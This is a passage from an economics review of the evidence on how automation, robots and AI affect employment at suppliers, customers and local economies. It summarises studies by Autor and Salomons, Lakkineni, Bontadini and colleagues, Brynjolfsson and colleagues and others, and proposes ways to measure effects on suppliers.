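| Internet and telecommunications | 50% | 22.3 points |
| Electricity | 45% | 12.6 points |
| Computer systems design and services | 32% | 11.3 points |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 32% | 1.1 points |
| Road transport | 32% | 0.5 points |
| Administrative and support services | 28% | 1.0 point |

Hauliers and professional firms grow because the economy grows, much as trade and transport in the invented region gained from higher exports. Only the first three industries on the list owe much of their growth to AI purchases. (Imports take back about 5 points of the gain for computer services.)

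Even these gains may not be local. Lennox and Dixon assume that of every $100 spent on AI services, $55 goes abroad to pay for developing AI models and for equipment. The other $45 goes to industries in Australia, with $21 going to telecommunications, $12.60 to electricity, $10 to computer services and $1.40 to other utilities. A county without a data centre might receive almost none of that $45.

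The two detailed models of 2026 are probably too optimistic about suppliers whose work AI can do. In the Australian model, a factory buys a fixed amount of accountancy per unit of output, so the accountants may automate their own tasks, but the factory never replaces them with AI. Brault and colleagues' model can't show this replacement, because its two sectors buy nothing from each other.

Dueñas and Mandel allow only a little replacement. With an elasticity of 0.33, a firm whose unit costs fell by 2 percent because of cheaper digital products would buy only about 0.7 percent less accountancy per unit of output. In Stevens's payment records, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell by almost 80 percent, and the sample's bias can't explain so large a difference. A forecaster could represent such a collapse with Leontief and Duchin's method, which allows any coefficient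 in a scenario, but would first have to know which suppliers the clients were going to drop.

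## Measured effects of automation on suppliers and customers

Each of those forecasts makes an assumption about how suppliers and customers will respond to automation. Economists have tried to measure these responses, first to productivity growth from any source, then to robots and other digital technology, and most recently to AI. The studies of robots and digital technology provide less evidence on suppliers than the studies of productivity growth, and the studies of AI provide the least.

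### Productivity growth and jobs from 1970 to 2007

In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) studied 28 industries in 19 developed countries. Industries with fast productivity growth tended to lose workers relative to other industries, yet total employment kept rising. Autor and Salomons wanted to know where the extra jobs came from.

Their measure of automation is total factor productivity growth, the growth in an industry's output that extra labour and capital don't explain. They estimate

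employment growth = b₁ × (own productivity growth) + b₂ × (suppliers' productivity growth) + b₃ × (customers' productivity growth) + (country, year, sector and business-cycle effects)

Each productivity term sums the current year and the previous five. The weights come from the Leontief inverse, so b₂ also covers suppliers' suppliers.

An industry's productivity is calculated partly from its employment, so an error in the job count would make the two move together even if neither affected the other. Autor and Salomons therefore use productivity growth in the same industry in other countries, so the figure for French carmaking comes from carmakers outside France.

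Higher productivity also raises national income, which people spend on the products of every industry. Autor and Salomons estimate this effect separately and find that an industry's employment grows by about 0.6 percent when the rest of the country's economy grows by 1 percent.

| Where the jobs change | Log points a year | Total over 37 years |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry that becomes more productive | −0.22 | −8.2 |
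| Among its customers | +0.35 | +13.1 |
| Among its suppliers | +0.05 | +1.9 |
| In all industries, through higher incomes | +0.30 | +11.1 |
| Net | +0.48 | +17.8 |

(A log point is roughly 1 percent. Autor and Salomons call the second row the supplier effect, because the productivity growth starts with suppliers.)

Dividing the net change by the own-industry loss gives an employment multiplier of about −2.2. For each job lost in an industry that became more productive, the country had a net gain of about 2.2 jobs. An oil-style multiplier would have predicted further losses. The results also match the theory that cost shocks travel downstream, since customers gain a lot and the effect on suppliers is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

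Autor and Salomons's ratio for the gain among customers is about 160 to 100, far larger than in the invented region, where exporters added only 6 jobs for every 100 that the service firms automated. This may be partly because productivity growth includes many improvements that replace nobody, such as a faster machine, while the invented region's entire saving came from replacing staff. Autor and Salomons say that their method can't separate the two kinds of growth.

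One of their results also doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, in which cheaper inputs let customers sell more and then hire. After a one-standard-deviation rise in suppliers' productivity, customers' employment grew by 0.97 log points, but their real value added grew by only 0.27, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Customers' total wage bill didn't measurably rise either. Noisy data may be hiding a rise in output, or something else may have raised employment in those industries.

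The mix of industries is a bigger problem when applying these results to AI. Much of the gain among customers came from productivity growth in telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance, transport and manufacturing. In the group that includes computing, legal and accountancy firms, measured productivity fell by 1.65 percent a year, so in the model this group reduces employment among its customers. The data therefore contain little evidence on what happens when office services become much cheaper.

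Supply links help predict which industries added jobs. Predictions from each industry's own productivity explain 34 percent of the variation in industries' contributions to employment growth. Adding the effects of suppliers and customers raises this to 45 percent, and adding final demand raises it to 61 percent. The increase from final demand is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final-demand effect is proportional to an industry's size, and large industries tend to contribute more jobs anyway.

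Autor and Salomons estimate that productivity growth reduced labour's share of value added by about 10 percent over the period, even though the number of jobs rose. Most of the reduction was in the industries where productivity grew, and no gain elsewhere offset it. A regional forecast of local spending therefore can't rely on the number of jobs alone, because spending depends on total pay.

Two economists published comments with the paper. John Haltiwanger pointed out that about 45 percent of the US industries had negative productivity growth over the whole period, which makes it hard to treat the measure as technical progress. An innovation may also lower an industry's productivity for several years while new firms experiment, so five years of history may be too short. Richard Rogerson objected that the estimates are conditional correlations. For instance, growing trade could change both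 productivity and employment in an industry, and by different amounts in each country. He also said that the equations leave out labour supply. If people respond to higher incomes by working less, total employment may not rise.

Even if the national estimates are right, a county with many of the automating firms and few of their customers could have most of the losses and little of the growth.

### The same method with newer data

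In *Innovations and Work*, Lakkineni repeated the exercise for 27 industries in 12 countries from 1995 to 2020. In these data, productivity growth takes seven or eight years to have its full effect, so Lakkineni added up the effects from seven earlier years instead of five. The table compares the effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in productivity on an industry's employment, in log points.

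| Whose productivity rises | Autor and Salomons | Lakkineni |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's own | −0.95 | −0.72 |
| Its suppliers' | +0.97 | +0.29 (n.s.) |
| Its customers' | +0.10 (n.s.) | −0.02 (n.s.) |

Lakkineni still finds a net gain in total employment, but a much smaller one, and suggests that AI and robots may affect work in fundamentally different ways from older technologies. The estimates can't establish that, because the 95 percent range for the effect of suppliers' productivity, about −0.6 to +1.1, includes both zero and the earlier estimate of 0.97. The sample is also less than a third the size of the original. But the net gain is weak evidence that automation still creates more jobs than it removes, because it now depends on estimates that aren't statistically significant.

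The final-demand effect also seems to disappear with more controls, though this is limited evidence against it. When Lakkineni controls only for broad sector, 1 percent growth in the rest of the economy is associated with 0.26 percent more employment in an industry. With a full set of controls, the estimate is −0.47 and not significant. But the full set includes a separate effect for each country in each year. National income has only one value per country per year, so these controls remove nearly all the variation the test needs.

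When customers became more productive, their suppliers' nominal value added rose by 1.2 log points, but the suppliers' employment didn't change. Their real output didn't measurably rise, so the increase probably came from higher prices. A forecaster who used the old labour coefficient to convert that increase into jobs would have predicted hiring that didn't happen.

### Robots, recessions and network tightness

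*Automation, Recessions, and Production Networks* (Klemp, 2026) studies the effect of industrial robots on wages in 24 EU countries from 2000 to 2014. Rising wages may lead firms to buy robots, so Klemp uses robot adoption in similar countries to isolate the adoption that local wages didn't cause.

Network tightness is how closely a country's industries are linked through their purchases from one another. In Klemp's model, wages recover after automation as technology improves the way people and machines do their tasks. A recession holds back this recovery by changing how strongly shocks pass from one industry to another, and the effect is larger in tighter networks.

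Suppose two countries in recession both have a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure, and the second has a network one standard deviation tighter than the first. Klemp estimates that the resulting wage loss is about 0.11 log points larger in the second country, or about $55 a year for someone who earns $50,000. The 0.11 figure doesn't give the size of the loss in either country.

The $55 figure is based on the assumption that Klemp uses "log point" to mean about 1 percent, as Autor and Salomons do. Some economists use the term for a full unit of the logarithm, which would make the extra loss about 10 percent, or $5,200. That seems far too large for a moderate difference in how closely industries are linked.

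On the smaller reading, the effect is modest. The evidence also comes from few separate episodes, because most of the recessions in the sample occurred during the financial crisis and the euro crisis, which hit many countries at once. Countries with tight networks may also differ in other ways, such as having more manufacturing. Still, the result is a reason for caution about multipliers, because a standard input-output model produces the same multipliers in a boom and a slump.

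### Job growth from 2012 to 2019

Bontadini, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to Digital Automation and Jobs in Global Value Chains*, look for supplier links in a different way. They start from an accounting identity for each industry in each country, which in simplified form is

jobs = (jobs per dollar of value added) × (industry's share of the value of final products) × (final demand)

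The middle term covers supplier links. It rises when other industries, at home or abroad, rely more on this one for the things they sell.

Take an invented haulage industry:

| | 2012 | 2019 | Contribution to job growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per $1m of value added | 10 | 8 | −500 |
| Share of the value of final products | 20% | 25% | +500 |
| Final demand | $1,000m | $1,200m | +400 |
| Jobs | 2,000 | 2,400 | +400 |

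Each factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors change. At 2012 levels of business, the fall from 10 jobs to 8 removes 400 jobs, and at 2019 levels it removes 600. Bontadini and colleagues take the average, which is 500 here.

In these data, rising final demand added jobs in every industry, and higher productivity removed them in almost all. The effect of supplier links varied much more across industries. They added many jobs in transport, internet services, and business and administrative services. In manufacturing, they made a large contribution only in computers and electronics, electrical equipment, and textiles.

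Bontadini and colleagues then ask whether these contributions were larger where industries were more exposed to digital automation. They consider nine families of technology, and measure exposure as

exposure = (similarity between the technology's patents and the industry's activities) × (the country's earlier investment in computer equipment per worker)

For manufacturing and services together, exposure has no clear relation to total employment. The contributions often cancel out. Exposure to 3D printing, for instance, is associated with fewer jobs through productivity and more jobs through final demand.

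Supplier links matter more when the analysis covers only manufacturing. The table gives the percentage-point change in employment associated with one more unit of exposure. A positive figure under productivity means more workers per dollar of value added.

| Technology | Productivity | Supplier links | Final demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | −0.09 | +0.06 | n.s. |
| Digital services | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
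| Food-delivery platforms and logistics | n.s. | +0.03 | n.s. |
| Health technology | +0.07 | −0.04 | n.s. |

Computer vision is the closest of these to current AI. Its pattern is consistent with factories needing fewer people to produce the same value but selling more to other industries. The signs are reversed for digital services, so a single "digital" multiplier would be wrong for at least one of them. In services, exposure is mainly associated with larger markets, both at home and through supplier links.

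Bontadini and colleagues describe these results as conditional correlations. A country might invest heavily in computers because its electronics exports are already booming, in which case jobs and exposure would rise together without one causing the other. Exposure measures how relevant a technology is to an industry and how well equipped the country is to use it, not whether any firm adopted it. With nine technologies and eight outcomes, each sample produces 72 estimates, of which three or four would look significant by chance.

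The accounting creates some of the offset between jobs lost to productivity and jobs gained from demand. If every price rises by 10 percent and nothing else changes, jobs per dollar fall and final demand in dollars rises, so the calculation shows equal job losses and gains. The regressions remove inflation that a whole country or a whole industry shares, but not price changes specific to one industry in one country.

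### Robots in the United States and Germany

Researchers can study a longer history of robot use than of AI use. According to Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2026), the United States had 35 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020. Most research on the local effects of robots compares places whose industries adopted many with places whose industries adopted few.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment and wages in US areas more exposed to robots fell relative to other areas between 1990 and 2007. Researchers who applied the same approach to Germany for 1994–2014 found no effect on total local employment. Growth in services made up for the lost manufacturing jobs, as Dueñas and Mandel also note. *Automation and Jobs* (Mammadov, 2026) finds that more robots were associated with fewer jobs in routine-intensive activities across 32 European countries.

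German factories mostly cut jobs by hiring fewer young people. Existing workers tended to stay with their employer, often in a different occupation. That would have protected local shops, since most workers whose tasks changed still had wages to spend.

Neither country's result tests an input-output model, because a local total combines the automated factories, their nearby suppliers, the shops and everyone else. The new German jobs were largely in business services, but the total can't show whether those firms supplied the automated factories, had no connection to them, or had taken over work the factories used to do themselves.

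### AI and local employment

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated the effect of AI on employment in US commuting zones between 2000 and 2020. They measure a zone's exposure by job growth in AI-related professions. A booming zone would hire more of these people for other reasons, so they predict exposure from the zone's mix of industries:

predicted exposure = Σ (industry's share of local employment) × (industry's adoption of AI)

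Researchers find that exposure to automation reduced local employment. Regional forecasts should try to match this kind of estimate because it covers the whole local economy, including suppliers and shops. But it doesn't show how much each contributed to the decline, and nearly all of the period studied came before generative AI.

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) uses newer data on essentially all US employers to compare the same industry in different states. A ProMarket article illustrates the method with oil companies. Those in Texas and Oklahoma employ programmers and bid writers in different proportions, so AI should affect the two states' oil industries differently. The measure uses staffing from before the pandemic, so later hiring can't influence it.

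A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to AI increased output by 7 percent. Employment rose by 4 percent where AI probably needs a person to work with it, and didn't change significantly where AI can do the task alone. If output rose by 7 percent in both cases, which is a guess, jobs per unit of output fell by about 3 percent in the first and 6.5 percent in the second. An input-output model would need these changes in its labour coefficient.

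The timing leaves some doubt about whether AI caused the effects, which begin in 2021. AI tools for businesses entered the market that year, but the economy was also recovering from the pandemic and many office workers were working from home. Johnston and Makridis control for anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. Remote work could still distort the comparison if it helped the same occupations that AI did.

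In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels use workers' reports of AI use rather than a score for what AI might do. State-level industries with more reported use had stronger output growth after 2020. Their employment was also higher, but the estimate is imprecise. The output pattern doesn't appear when they use data from a Census Bureau survey of firms, which vary only by industry. They treat their results as descriptive.

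### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of lower employment is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10 percent. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

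Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. The losses among young people are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. They come mostly from employers hiring less, as with robots in Germany.

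Regional multipliers usually start from a count of jobs lost at one employer, so they are hard to apply to a firm that stops recruiting juniors without announcing layoffs. Its current staff go on spending their wages locally, and the loss builds up over years as people retire or leave and nobody replaces them.

AI may not have caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that some of the divergence between occupations predates ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample also includes only firms that were present throughout, few of which have under ten employees. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, identifies rising interest rates as another possible cause. US rates began to rise in March 2022, and two studies found that hiring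 in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates explain later years less convincingly, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Other evidence in the review also suggests the overall effect is small so far. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. Employment at firms that bought business AI tools grew by 10 percent over the next two years, but they may have been growing already, and some of their growth may have come at rivals' expense.

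### Missing evidence on suppliers

None of these AI studies estimates how a firm's adoption of AI affects jobs at its suppliers or customers. The controls that make Johnston and Makridis's comparison more reliable also remove much of that effect. For example, if AI made accountancy cheaper and this helped every industry in Oklahoma equally, they would attribute the gain to statewide conditions that year, not to AI.

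A direct estimate could use Autor and Salomons's equation with AI in place of productivity:

supplier's job growth = b₁ × (its own AI use) + b₂ × Σ (customer's share of its sales) × (customer's AI use) + (other causes)

If b₂ is negative, suppliers lose jobs when their customers use AI. To estimate b₂, researchers need to know who sells to whom, how much AI each firm uses, and how many people the suppliers employ and where. Ramp's payment records, which showed the fall in spending on freelancers, include what its clients pay for AI and outside services, but not employment at the firms they pay. ADP has employment figures but not sales between firms. Researchers would have to link the two kinds of record, and Ramp and ADP might have few clients in common.

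Prices are missing as well. Revenue alone can't show whether clients have replaced a supplier with AI or the supplier has automated and cut its price. For the call-centre company TP, researchers would also need to know the number of calls.

Public data allow a rougher estimate. Researchers could take AI exposure scores for each industry in each state, use an input-output table to calculate the average exposure of that industry's customers, and test whether this average predicts employment after accounting for the industry's own exposure. The Canadian study of the oil crash measured supplier exposure in much the same way. But that crash hit one industry at a known time, and the many suppliers that sold it almost nothing made a good comparison group. AI reached most office-based industries within a few years, and firms that trade with one another often employ people in the same occupations.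 An accountancy firm with highly exposed customers is itself highly exposed, so it is hard to tell whether it lost jobs because of its customers' use of AI or its own.
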